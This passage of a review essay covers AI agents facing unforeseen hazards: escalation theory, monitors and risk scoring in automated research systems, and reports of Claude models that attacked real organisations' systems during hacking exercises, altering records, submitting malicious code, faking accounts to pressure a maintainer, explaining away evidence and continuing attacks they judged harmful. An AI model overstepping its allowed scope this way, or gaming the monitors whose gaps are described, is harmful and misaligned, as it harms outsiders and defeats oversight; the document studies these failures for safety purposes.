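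These are upper limits, and a real agent might need less help, especially if it started with a set of solved cases. But a description of a biological method would surely need more than 20 numbers, and with that many, the theorem gives almost no guarantee that the agent will ever stop asking. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor. The agent can abstain, which always earns 0, or commit to an action that earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. An input's unfamiliarity is its distance from a point where committing is known to be good. The agent commits only within a trusted region around that point, and abstains wherever its experience shows that committing does harm. If the inputs all come from one fixed source, the agent's average regret approaches zero.

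They also prove that caution can't help if every input is far away. Suppose a run has 1,000 inputs, all at a distance of 1,000. In one possible world, committing always earns 1. In another, it earns 1 minus the distance, or −999. An agent that always abstains gives up 1,000 points in the good world, and one that commits even once loses 999 in the bad world. Abstaining never reveals which world the agent is in, so the agent can't do better by waiting. The main advantage of escalating over abstaining is that an agent learns something each time it asks a mentor.

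### Instructions as evidence of what the designers had in mind

The agents described so far learn what to do from a mentor's choices, but a research system also has written instructions, such as a list of prohibitions. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) suggests that an agent should treat its instructions as evidence of what its designers wanted in the settings they had in mind, rather than as a complete definition of what they want everywhere.

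In their example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target. She expects dirt paths and grass lawns, so her reward function, the formula that scores the robot's behaviour, rewards reaching the target and slightly penalises walking on grass. It doesn't occur to her to mention lava. A robot that takes the formula literally will walk through lava if that is the shortest way.

The alternative is for the robot to consider many formulas that Alice might really have meant. The probability that she would write a particular formula, if her true wishes were w, is proportional to

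exp(β × V)

where V is how good the resulting behaviour would be, according to w, in the setting she designed for, and β is how competent the robot assumes her to be. Because that setting had no lava, an Alice who hates lava and an Alice who likes it would have written the same formula. What she wrote is therefore no evidence about lava, though it is good evidence about grass.

The robot then has to choose a route despite this uncertainty. Suppose the detour around the lava loses 2 points, and crossing it might be worth −10, 0 or +10 points, all equally likely. Crossing is worth 0 on average, so a robot that maximised its average score would cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a later extension, describes the aim as choosing actions whose reward varies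 little across the plausible formulas.

They tested this in a simulated grid. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. When the robot had a sensor that identified each type of ground, the method reliably avoided the lava, while a robot that followed the formula literally often walked into it. The method did almost as well when the robot had only 50 raw measurements of each square and no label for lava. It did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. The classifier could label lava as "target", just as a classifier trained only on cats and dogs labels an airplane "dog". The planner then received that misleading label instead of the unusual measurements.

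Under this approach, the system doesn't treat the lack of a prohibition on the bacterial scheme as permission. People who wanted to stop engineered genes from spreading could have written the same hazard list as people who didn't care, if both were thinking only of poisons, explosives and pathogens. To reason this way, the system needs to know which settings the list's writers considered, and it must include "the spread of a gene is bad" among the wishes they might have had. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't be expected to work if none of the candidates is close to the true wishes.

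The method also can't distinguish bad surprises from good ones. A robot that avoids lava because Alice never mentioned lava would avoid an unexpected pot of gold for the same reason. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be the key to solving this.

### Pessimism about unknown unknowns

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) applies worst-case reasoning to an agent's beliefs about how the world works. The agent has many models of the world and a probability for each. It adds models to a set, from most to least probable, until their total probability exceeds a level β, then chooses the plan with the best worst case across those models.

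For example, suppose an agent has three models with probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. A new method would be worth 0.8 under the first, 0.7 under the second and 0 under the third, while a familiar method is worth 0.5 under all of them. With β = 0.95, the agent considers only the first two models and picks the new method, whose worst case is 0.7. With β = 0.98, it must also consider the third model, so it picks the familiar method.

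Cohen and Hutter's agent hands a decision to its mentor when every plan has a worst-case value of zero. It may also do so when the mentor seems likely to achieve much more than the agent's own cautious plan would. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while the probability that it asks the mentor falls to zero.

Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. Take any such event E that a program of limited complexity could recognise. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by its own action is at least

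1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the prior probability of the true model of the world. The proof imagines a twin of the true model that is identical until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Since E has never happened, the twin has fitted every observation as well as the true model has, and c is the constant ratio of its probability to the true model's. A sufficiently pessimistic agent always includes the twin, so any plan that causes E has a worst case of zero. With w = 0.1 and c = 0.01, the agent needs β = 0.99999 for a 99% guarantee.

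This is the closest theoretical result to a safeguard against hazards nobody has listed, because the designers don't need to describe E or even think of it. However, the calculation is intractable except in very simple worlds, and Cohen and Hutter offer it as a model for practical approximations. The theorem also covers harmless events that have never happened before, so a very pessimistic system would refer the new table salt crystals to its mentor as well as the bacteria.

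*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why training an agent to stay close to human behaviour can fail to give the same protection in new situations. Developers commonly train language models this way, with a penalty for straying from a base model that imitates people. Even an ideal imitator can't predict with certainty what people would do in a new situation, so it has to give some probability to actions they would never take. If that probability is 1 in 1,000 for some action, an agent that always takes it receives a penalty of only log 1,000, or about 6.9, whereas a penalty measured against people's actual behaviour would be infinite.

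They prove that a nearly reward-maximising plan can stay close to the imitator after a simple unprecedented event, and the bound doesn't depend directly on how much human behaviour the imitator has seen. When they trained a language model this way, it exploited the imitator's uncertainty. They describe the results as bad but not catastrophic, and propose replacing the imitator with one that asks for help when it is uncertain.

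### Whether similar cases are really similar

The guarantees for agents that ask a mentor depend on how the distance between cases is measured. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. A spot of 3 mm and one of 3.1 mm usually carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, the right advice for the two spots would differ, and a sound measure would have to place them far apart.

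The agent only needs to know how far each new input is from earlier ones, not how to describe its inputs in full. But the proofs assume that it measures this distance perfectly, which the 2025 paper compares to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector. Existing image detectors are far from perfect and often respond to an image's style instead of the kind of thing it shows. The assumption is necessary, because without local generalization, avoiding catastrophe is impossible even if the mentor's rule is simple and the inputs are well spread.

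The assumption could fail, as it could for two drug impurities that differ only in a small reactive group. A measure based on the organism, the enzyme and the type of plastic might place the gene-swapping bacteria close to an ordinary clean-up method that a reviewer had permitted. The agent would then go ahead without asking. To prevent this, the measure has to include whether the gene can move between species, so its designer has to know that this matters.

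### A mentor who understands less than the agent

Even with a perfect measure of distance, the agent is only guaranteed to be about as safe as its mentor. If the mentor has a 37% chance of getting through a run without a catastrophe, an agent with the same chance has zero regret. Plaut, Zhu and Russell say that high-stakes uses need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one, it may be better to avoid the use.

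A mentor can be safe without being an expert. According to Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, Kosoy showed in 2019 that an agent can learn to do better than its mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes the best one. Cohen and Hutter give a simple case in which the mentor flips a coin, earning 1 for heads and 0.5 for tails. The mentor averages 0.75, and the agent learns to choose heads more often. In both cases the mentor's weakness is a lack of skill, not a failure to recognise danger.

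The mentors in these models also show what they would do themselves, whereas a reviewer of hazard rulings has to judge a plan that the system came up with. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor might not recognise that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if it is so complicated that the mentor would never carry it out unaided. A microbiologist who would never have thought of the bacterial scheme might therefore approve it. Asking "What would you do here?" could be safer than asking "May I do this?", because somebody who doesn't understand the discovery would probably leave it alone. The operator would then lose the discovery if it was harmless.

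The theory doesn't help if the agent sees a danger that the mentor misses. In Plaut et al.'s algorithms, an agent that asks about an unfamiliar case does whatever the mentor would do. If the mentor permits the bacteria, the agent proceeds, and its regret doesn't increase because the mentor would have made the same mistake. Cohen and Hutter's theorem similarly doesn't cover disasters that the mentor's own choices cause.

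An operator could close part of this gap by letting either party stop the work. Suppose the agent would miss 20% of hazards and the reviewer 40%. If their misses are independent, both would miss 8%, compared with 40% if the reviewer always makes the final decision. This rule would also stop harmless methods more often, and its benefit would disappear if the agent and the reviewer had learned from the same list and overlooked the same hazards. The agent could also explain its concern, which the models don't allow for, but the reviewer's ruling would then depend partly on whether the agent's explanation was right.

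If neither the agent nor its mentor can judge the discovery, the only safe choice left is to abstain, and Liaw and Plaut's second theorem shows that an agent facing only such discoveries would have to abstain forever. Making the first mistakes recoverable would avoid this. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues suggest that future models could let agents learn from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic, as a person who has had food poisoning becomes more careful about food. For the bacteria, this might mean a trial in sealed tanks of soil, where the gene could spread without reaching anything that matters. The trial would reveal the hazard only if somebody thought to check the other bacteria for the gene.

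## Safety checks inside automated research systems

The theoretical agents ask a mentor when they are unsure, but existing systems that plan research tend to rely on automatic checks, which accept, change or refuse the work without consulting anyone. Some of these checks cover only the opening request, and others continue as the project develops.

### Screening the opening request

Google's Co-Scientist turns a scientist's research goal into hypotheses and experiment plans. Several AI agents, all built on Gemini models, propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament of debates. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) tested the classifiers that reject dangerous or unethical goals. They used language models to produce 1,200 dangerous goals on 40 topics and slightly more than 2,000 safe ones, and report that the system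 "successfully passed all checks".

If that means it made no errors, the result is strong for goals of this kind. A screen that missed 0.25% of such goals would have only a 5% chance of getting through 1,200 without a miss. The test also included safe goals, so a screen that rejected everything would have failed. But the goals are not public (Google will share them on request), and the set can't include a hazard that neither the researchers nor the language models thought of.

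The test also covers only the goal. "Find a way to clean up plastic waste" should pass any sensible screen, because nothing in it is dangerous. The gene-swapping bacteria appear only when the system proposes methods, after the goal has been checked. Gottweis and colleagues recognise that safe goals can lead to unsafe hypotheses, so Co-Scientist reviews hypotheses separately, monitors the direction of the research, alerts users to possible dangers and leaves final decisions to scientists. The published test doesn't measure how well those later safeguards work.

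A lack of biological knowledge is probably not the main obstacle. In one experiment, researchers asked Co-Scientist how certain mobile pieces of DNA, which can carry antibiotic-resistance genes, spread to many species of bacteria. It proposed that they use the tails of different viruses to enter new hosts, which matched a discovery the researchers had not yet published. A system that can work this out could probably also foresee the spread of a plastic-digesting gene, if some step in the process prompted it to consider the question. However, stricter screening can also block useful research, and a screen that refused every question about the spread of resistance would have prevented this result.

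### Four separate monitors

*SafeScientist* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that takes a research request, has several AI agents discuss it, uses simulated laboratory tools and drafts a paper. One safety monitor screens the request. Later, a second monitor joins the agents' discussion, a third checks how they use tools, and an ethics reviewer revises the paper.

SafeChecker, part of the request monitor, labels each request "pass", "warning" or "reject". A warning means the research is risky but still worth exploring, so the work continues. SafeChecker's 17 risk categories are ways of tricking a language model, such as role-play or encoding a request to disguise it, so they don't help with an honest request that leads to a dangerous method.

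To test the system, Zhu and colleagues made SciSafetyBench, a set of 240 research tasks in six fields. Language models proposed the tasks, and experts kept only the risky ones. Some kinds of risk involve no bad intent. For example, one request is to improve soil bacteria that supply crops with nitrogen, which could cause ecological damage, and another is for a protocol for handling toxic beryllium dust.

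In the main comparison, SafeScientist rejected 90% of 20 biology tasks and averaged 4.83 out of 5 for safety. Without the request monitor, it rejected none and averaged 3.30, while two earlier research systems scored 2.45. But every refusal automatically earns a 5. Eighteen refusals at 5 and two completed tasks at 3.3 average exactly 4.83, so refusals account for the monitor's whole effect on the score. A program that refused every request would have scored 5. Because the benchmark contains no harmless tasks, it can't distinguish good judgement from refusing everything.

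### How risk accumulates in SciTrace

SafeScientist's monitors work separately, so a warning about an idea doesn't reach the monitor that checks the tools. *SciTrace* (Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026) extended the system to carry warnings forward. A SciTrace project passes through four stages, called Thinker, Experimenter, Writer and Reviewer. At each stage, a language model examines the current work, all the warnings so far and any relevant checks saved from earlier in the session. It then assigns one of five risk levels (safe, low-risk, warning, high-risk or block) and recommends whether to proceed, modify the work, flag it or block it.

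The project's overall level is the highest that any check has assigned, but certain pairs of hazard categories raise it one step further. For example, suppose the Thinker stage assigns "warning" for dual-use biology (biology that people could misuse) and the Experimenter stage assigns "low-risk" for hazardous synthesis. The highest level is "warning", but this pair raises the project to "high-risk".

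A separate verifier checks each tool call, such as a database search or a simulation, together with all the calls before it. It calculates

s = 0.4H + 0.4C + r

where H is 1 if the research request is harmful, C is 1 if the calls form a dangerous combination, and r is 0, 0.1 or 0.2 if the call itself looks safe, uncertain or unsafe. The verifier allows the call if s is below 0.4, modifies it from 0.4 to 0.5, and blocks it above 0.5.

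With these numbers, an "uncertain" rating never changes the decision. It can only raise the score from 0 to 0.1, from 0.4 to 0.5 or from 0.8 to 0.9, and none of these steps crosses a threshold. Even a call rated unsafe goes ahead if H and C are both 0, because its score is 0.2. SciTrace records the verifier's findings, so a doubt could still influence a later check.

SciTrace has nine hazard categories:

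- hazardous synthesis
- dual-use biology
- radiological and nuclear work
- data privacy
- cybersecurity
- data exfiltration, meaning the piecing together of sensitive data
- misinformation
- environmental harm
- dangerous combinations of harmless-looking steps.

There is no category for an unknown hazard. The model might classify the plastic-digesting bacteria as environmental harm, but only if it identified that the gene could spread. If it detected a possible problem but couldn't identify the hazard, it could record this only under one of the named hazards.

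After modifying or blocking a call, SciTrace suggests a safer alternative and continues. Swaminathan and colleagues don't describe any step where a person takes over. In their experiments, the same language model did both the research and the safety checks, so it could easily overlook the same hazard in both roles.

### What the whole sequence reveals

In one biology task, the agent looked up genetic data on a dangerous bacterium, searched for resistance genes and requested the predicted structure of a resistance protein. SafeScientist approved all three calls because each is routine. SciTrace's verifier flagged the three calls together as something that could help someone engineer resistance. With H = 0, C = 1 and r = 0, the score was 0.4. The verifier instructed the agent to use a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli* instead.

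Swaminathan and colleagues found 80 tasks in which SafeScientist had approved every call but GPT-4o judged the whole sequence unsafe. SciTrace caught 63 of them, or 79%. It did worst in information science, where it caught nine of 14. In one sequence that it missed, an agent auditing data access looked up employees, matched them to their publications and retrieved their salary bands. SciTrace's definition of data exfiltration covers this kind of sequence, but its verifier scored it 0. Swaminathan and colleagues explain that the verifier works best on sequences that retrieve information, then synthesise and optimise something physical. If the verifier can miss a listed hazard because it takes an unfamiliar form, it could also miss an unlisted one.

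The next table shows what each part of SciTrace contributed when the researchers used Qwen2.5-72B, an open language model.

| Version | Tasks rejected | Safe tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| SafeScientist | 87.0% | 78.1% |
| With warnings carried forward | 89.5% | 79.2% |
| With tool sequences checked | 86.8% | 89.7% |
| SciTrace (both) | 93.0% | 92.5% |

Across four language models, SciTrace raised the share of safe tool calls by an average of 14.3 percentage points over SafeScientist. Most of this improvement came from examining the sequence of calls, while carrying warnings forward did little by itself. SciTrace also raised the rejection rate for attacks, such as disguised requests and malicious agents, by an average of 24.7 percentage points.

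The size of these gains is uncertain. In an informal check on 60 tasks, GPT-4o's safety scores correlated with human scores at about 0.81 in biology and chemistry, but only about 0.62 in physics and materials science. The SciTrace paper reports a tool-safety rate of 81% for SafeScientist with GPT-4o, whereas Zhu and colleagues measured 50% with ordinary users and 47.5% with malicious ones. Chance may also account for a couple of percentage points. The verifier can't give a score between 0.6 and 0.8, so blocking calls above 0.6 should give the same result as blocking them above 0.7, yet the reported rates are 90.8% and 88.8%.

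The paper also reports that Co-Scientist rejected only 12% to 20% of the benchmark's tasks. Swaminathan and colleagues ran their comparison on models such as Llama and Qwen. Because Google hasn't released Co-Scientist's full code, they presumably used a rebuilt version that lacked Google's classifiers, so the rejection rate is weak evidence about Google's own screening.

### The price of checking everything

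SciTrace took 37% to 44% longer per project than SafeScientist. Its false alarm rate is unknown because Swaminathan and colleagues tested it only on risky tasks.

More checks create more opportunities for false alarms. Suppose each check wrongly flags harmless work 2% of the time, and the errors are independent. A single check of the opening request then stops 2% of harmless projects. A project with four stages and four tool calls goes through eight checks, so its chance of at least one false alarm is

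1 − 0.98⁸ ≈ 0.15

With 100 checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%. SciTrace also applies closer scrutiny at later stages after a warning, so one false alarm makes another more likely. The overall level is a maximum, so later reassuring results can't lower it.

Whether the extra checks justify their false alarms depends on what happens after a flag. If 10 of 10,000 projects are hazardous and five of those hazards appear only midway, eight checks per project would produce about 1,300 more false alarms than one check, but could catch those five hazards. With the losses used earlier (1,000 for a miss, 10 for refusing harmless work and 1 for a review), catching them reduces the total loss by 5,000. If a reviewer looks at each flag, the extra false alarms add back about 1,300, so the additional checks are worthwhile. If the system refuses flagged work without review, they add about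 13,000, and a single check is better.

Modifying the work should usually disrupt research less than refusing it, but it can still defeat the purpose. The agent in the resistance example was looking for weaknesses that new drugs could target, and SciTrace did not rate the request as harmful. Results from a harmless strain's protein may not apply to the dangerous strain. A reviewer could have asked who wanted the result, as a DNA supplier does when an order is flagged, and perhaps allowed the original plan.

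### A laboratory that carries out the plan

The tests of SafeScientist and SciTrace used simulated laboratory equipment, but AutoDNA, a system that scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described in *Nature* in 2026, runs real experiments. Turner (2026) explains in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that AutoDNA's AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into a molecular biology experiment and coordinate the instruments. In one demonstration, AutoDNA stored a digital message in DNA and read it back.

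Before running an experiment, AutoDNA tests its instrument code in a simulation. The simulation could catch a mistake such as taking a measurement before the sample is in the machine. It wouldn't catch a dangerous experiment with correct code, so the laboratory could still grow the plastic-digesting bacteria. In a commentary on the study, James Zou wrote that "operational safety is not the same as biosecurity" and called for screening experiments before they begin.

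Julius Lucks, a synthetic biologist, objected to the lack of human oversight: "You set up this operation, and then you're not in the loop." Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's creators, replied that the laboratory would need a dedicated safety plan, with steps that require human authorisation and a way to monitor and pause experiments. These measures would make escalation possible, but someone would still have to decide which experiments need authorisation.

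Turner cautions against overstating the present danger. People built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals and dealt with some equipment failures. The demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA, not cells or animals. The study doesn't show that a novice could use AutoDNA for dangerous work.

### Tests built from known hazards

The table compares the systems that screen for hazards. It omits AutoDNA because the only check Turner describes is the simulation, which has no hazard categories and can't flag misuse.

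| | Co-Scientist | SafeScientist | SciTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard categories | 40 test topics, not listed | 17 kinds of prompt attack, plus a general risk label | Nine |
| Can it return "unknown"? | Not in the published test, where it accepts or rejects a goal | No, and a "warning" lets work continue | Only "uncertain" for a tool call, which doesn't change the decision |
| After a flag | Rejects the goal, or alerts the user to a risky direction | Refuses or tries to correct the work | Modifies or blocks the work |
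| Tested on hazards outside its categories? | No such test reported | No, only on its authors' four types of risk | No, its categories come from the benchmark's own labels |

In *ForesightSafety Bench*, Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) criticise existing safety tests for concentrating on known hazards, but their own benchmark also uses a fixed list of 94 kinds of risk. Nearly all the language models they tested were much weaker on scientific risks than on basic content safety.

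A developer could simulate an unforeseen hazard by removing a known one from a system's checks. For SciTrace, the developer would delete environmental harm from the categories and saved checks, then run projects with ecological risks alongside harmless ones. The share of risky projects that SciTrace failed to flag would be its miss rate for a hazard missing from its list, and the share of harmless projects it flagged would be its false-alarm rate. The results would probably be too optimistic, because the underlying language model would still have been trained on text about ecological damage.

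## Claude agents that took real systems for simulated ones

Wrong rulings in the simulated tests of SafeScientist and SciTrace harmed nobody, but in 2026 several AI agents made them on the open internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during what they had been told was an exercise.

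All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, which test hacking skill by having a model find a secret piece of data on a target machine. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The instructions didn't list which systems were in scope, so a model that found a new system had to decide whether it was part of the exercise, and therefore open to attack, or belonged to an outsider. The models ran without the cyber safeguards of released versions.

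| Model | How it classified the systems it attacked | How the attack ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | The session ran out of time |
| Internal research model | Other contestants' targets in a replica of the internet | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Real, but included in the exercise | The system stopped responding |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | It used up its allowance of text |

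These incidents and a separate one in Britain involve three failures: never questioning a category, explaining away evidence against it, and taking an action despite judging it harmful. Better uncertainty estimates would help with some of these failures more than others.

### Accepting a category without checking it

Opus 4.7 came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It noted that the company's website was real, then downloaded and altered user records. To find out why, Anthropic restarted the model from various points in the transcript and added questions or new evidence. When asked, the model said 89% of the time that the company was real, but it also said 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the system. When re-run without such questions, the model brought up authorisation in its reasoning only 1.5% of the time.

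Evidence that the company was real made no difference, because the model already accepted that. It interacted with the company's system in about 69% of the original re-runs and 67% of those with a record showing that the business was years old. Forbidding access reduced this to 23% when the notice was on the system, with the model only reading data in nearly all of those runs, and to zero when the message came from the operator.

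A better uncertainty estimate could help here if it covered permission as well as facts. Asking for a number may not be enough, since Opus 4.7 once gave a 95% probability that it was authorised. When Anthropic asked who had given permission and whether that permission covered a real company's system, the model answered every time that it did not. An operator could similarly ask a research system which rule permits each new method.

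### Explaining the evidence away

Mythos 5 had stronger reasons to doubt that the systems were simulated. It reached real web addresses and met real defences against automated sign-ups. Outside security companies' scanners also installed malicious software it had published. It wrote that one of the defences "smells like the REAL internet", but in the next step decided that the internet was probably simulated. It treated the scanners as scripted parts of the exercise.

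Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that a system was real, but not while it was pursuing the task. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each result it had received during the incident, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly judged only 1% that way. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed whether the rest were real or simulated.

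The internal research model investigated more carefully. Its tests gave mixed evidence, including genuine security certificates and some replies that seemed too fast. The model read 31% of this evidence as pointing to the real internet and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. A fresh copy read 66% of the evidence as pointing to the real internet. When Anthropic replayed this stage, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time.

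An agent that has seen mostly simulations can reasonably start out somewhat sceptical that its surroundings are real. Suppose it is 99.9% sure that they are simulated, then sees something 20 times as likely on the real internet. The probability that the internet is real rises from 0.1% to about 2%. A second independent piece of equally strong evidence raises it to 29%, and a third to 89%. But if the agent assumes that the simulation would be a perfect replica, no evidence can change its estimate, because everything it sees is equally likely either way.

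Even a low estimate of the chance that a system is real can require escalation. Mythos 5 once put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was proceeding, it lowered the figure to "1 to 2% or less". With the losses used earlier, the threshold for escalating is 0.1%, so the first estimate was 50 times the threshold. In similar conversations where the model admitted some chance of harm, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time.

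Better uncertainty estimates could help here, but they would probably have to come from outside the run. An operator could simply show each piece of evidence separately to a fresh copy of the model, but would also need to know how often that copy mistakes a simulation for the real internet. Reading the agent's reasoning is less reliable. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which led it to conclude that nothing was real. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed.

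### Judging an attack harmful and continuing it

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. The model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

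In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the model. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their earlier history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code, removed misleading words such as "persona", and inserted up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. The model continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns while another AI model simulated the results of its actions, so nothing reached the internet. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, for a total of 225 runs per model.

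The clarifications did not reduce Mythos 5's attack rate. With all 16 in place, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting preparations as well as completed attacks. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, even with only about four clarifications in place. An explicit section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" worked much better than the factual clarifications alone, but the model still attacked in three of 25 runs.

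Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued attacks that they described as harmful when asked. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The gap between the six models' answers and their actions depended on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, the contradiction was clear in just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Anthropic found a similar gap in its own incident. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan and was given stronger evidence that it was on the real internet, it acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of re-runs, up from about 11%, but still acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time. It abandoned its original route only when told unambiguously that the system was on the public internet, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated alternative.

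Better uncertainty estimates can't fix this failure, because the model already answered correctly when asked. Tests of self-knowledge would not reveal it, since they compare a model's confidence with its answers, not its actions. The software around the agent could require a separate ruling before each consequential action and block the action if the ruling is "harmful".

When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, it stopped immediately 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but 40% if it had taken three more turns since. A prohibition in a research system's opening instructions could similarly lose its effect by the time the system proposes a dangerous method.

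### Stopping, giving up and reporting

None of the four models that Anthropic investigated consulted a person before attacking, and no human took part in the runs. The early Opus 4.6 came closest to escalating. It accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that the task was impossible and tried to abort, but another configuration mistake had disabled the abort command. It tried to abort seven more times during the run, while also attacking an outsider's system.

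The internal research model was the only one to stop after recognising a real target. In a July statement quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, Anthropic called this "the behavior we most want to see". But in later replays from the same point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each further ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might continue indefinitely.

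It helped far more when Anthropic told the model that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. When restarted from the point where its target had disappeared, the model gave up within four turns every time. When restarted from its later deliberation about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns 40% of the time. It is therefore better to offer this option before the agent starts looking for another way to finish.

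A model may also recognise a problem and not report it. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary questions, but in 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators would not read. This is a small effect in one transcript, and the model never tried to hide evidence of its actions. The difference is still a problem for escalation, which depends on the model telling the operator about its doubts.

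### How the explanations changed

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, and suggested that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. In August it still blamed a "failure of operational security", but added that its models were not "perfectly aligned", as TechSpot reported. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models were also reckless and biased in how they read evidence, and that it had inferred too much from what Claude said it believed.

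Järviniemi and colleagues similarly concluded that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning". They listed 15 invalid arguments that models gave about the maintainer, all supporting the claim that the maintainer was simulated. One treated the date, 2026, as a sign of simulation, although Mythos 5 had come into use in June of that year. Less capable Claude models made fewer such arguments, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers suspect that training rewarded models for reaching conclusions that let them finish a task, but had no access to the training data.

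Anthropic did have access and found no single cause. Many of its training environments are simulations, which may have taught the models to assume they are in one when in doubt. Anthropic had also prepared exercises with impossible tasks, in which the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. It left these out of the final Mythos 5's training, partly because it worried that they made the model lazy. It also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Such training favours carrying on over asking. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. A version trained with more of them averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

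### Whether newer models do better

Newer Claude models attacked less often in two sets of simulated tests. Järviniemi and colleagues used 100 hacking scenarios and counted attempts to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Anthropic used an automated tester that tried to provoke misbehaviour, and counted runs with any severely harmful action, including faking an identity.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code (AISI) | Took a severely harmful action (Anthropic) |
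|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Not included |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Not included |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Not included |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Not included |

A model can have a zero in the table without having recognised the harm. When GPT-5.5 held back, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that attacking would be harmful or out of scope.

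The two organisations also differ over why newer Claude models improved, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) points out. Anthropic credits changes in training, and its comparison of two versions of Mythos 5 supports that. Järviniemi and colleagues say the newer models may have recognised the scenarios as tests. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models raised it much more often. Anthropic's comparison doesn't settle the question, because it also used simulated scenarios.

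How OpenAI's models compare depends heavily on the test. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its permitted targets in 48% of cases on hard or impossible tasks, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But in AISI's scenarios, Astra tried to deliver malicious code more than four times as often as Sol. Astra also correctly stated in 89% of AISI's runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so those runs can't show what it would do on the real internet.

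## Mirror bacteria, a hazard that was on no list

The Claude agents misjudged an attack on a stranger's computer, a kind of harm that everybody recognises, but scientists took decades to work out that mirror bacteria could cause serious harm. These cells are hypothetical, and some of the biologists who once hoped to build them now want to prevent anyone from doing so.

Many molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right glove, a property called chirality, or handedness. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. In a mirror bacterium, these molecules would all have the opposite handedness. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) explains that such a cell couldn't evolve from existing life, because evolution works in small steps and can't reverse every molecule at once.

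By itself, a mirror bacterium would work like its ordinary counterpart. But immune systems and the viruses that infect bacteria recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, and they may not recognise mirrored shapes.

### When isolation looked like safety

Early supporters of the idea saw this mismatch as an advantage. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* (2026), George Church and Ed Regis proposed in their book *Regenesis* that mirror life could be a self-contained system that wouldn't affect other life, so industry could use it without worrying about infections.

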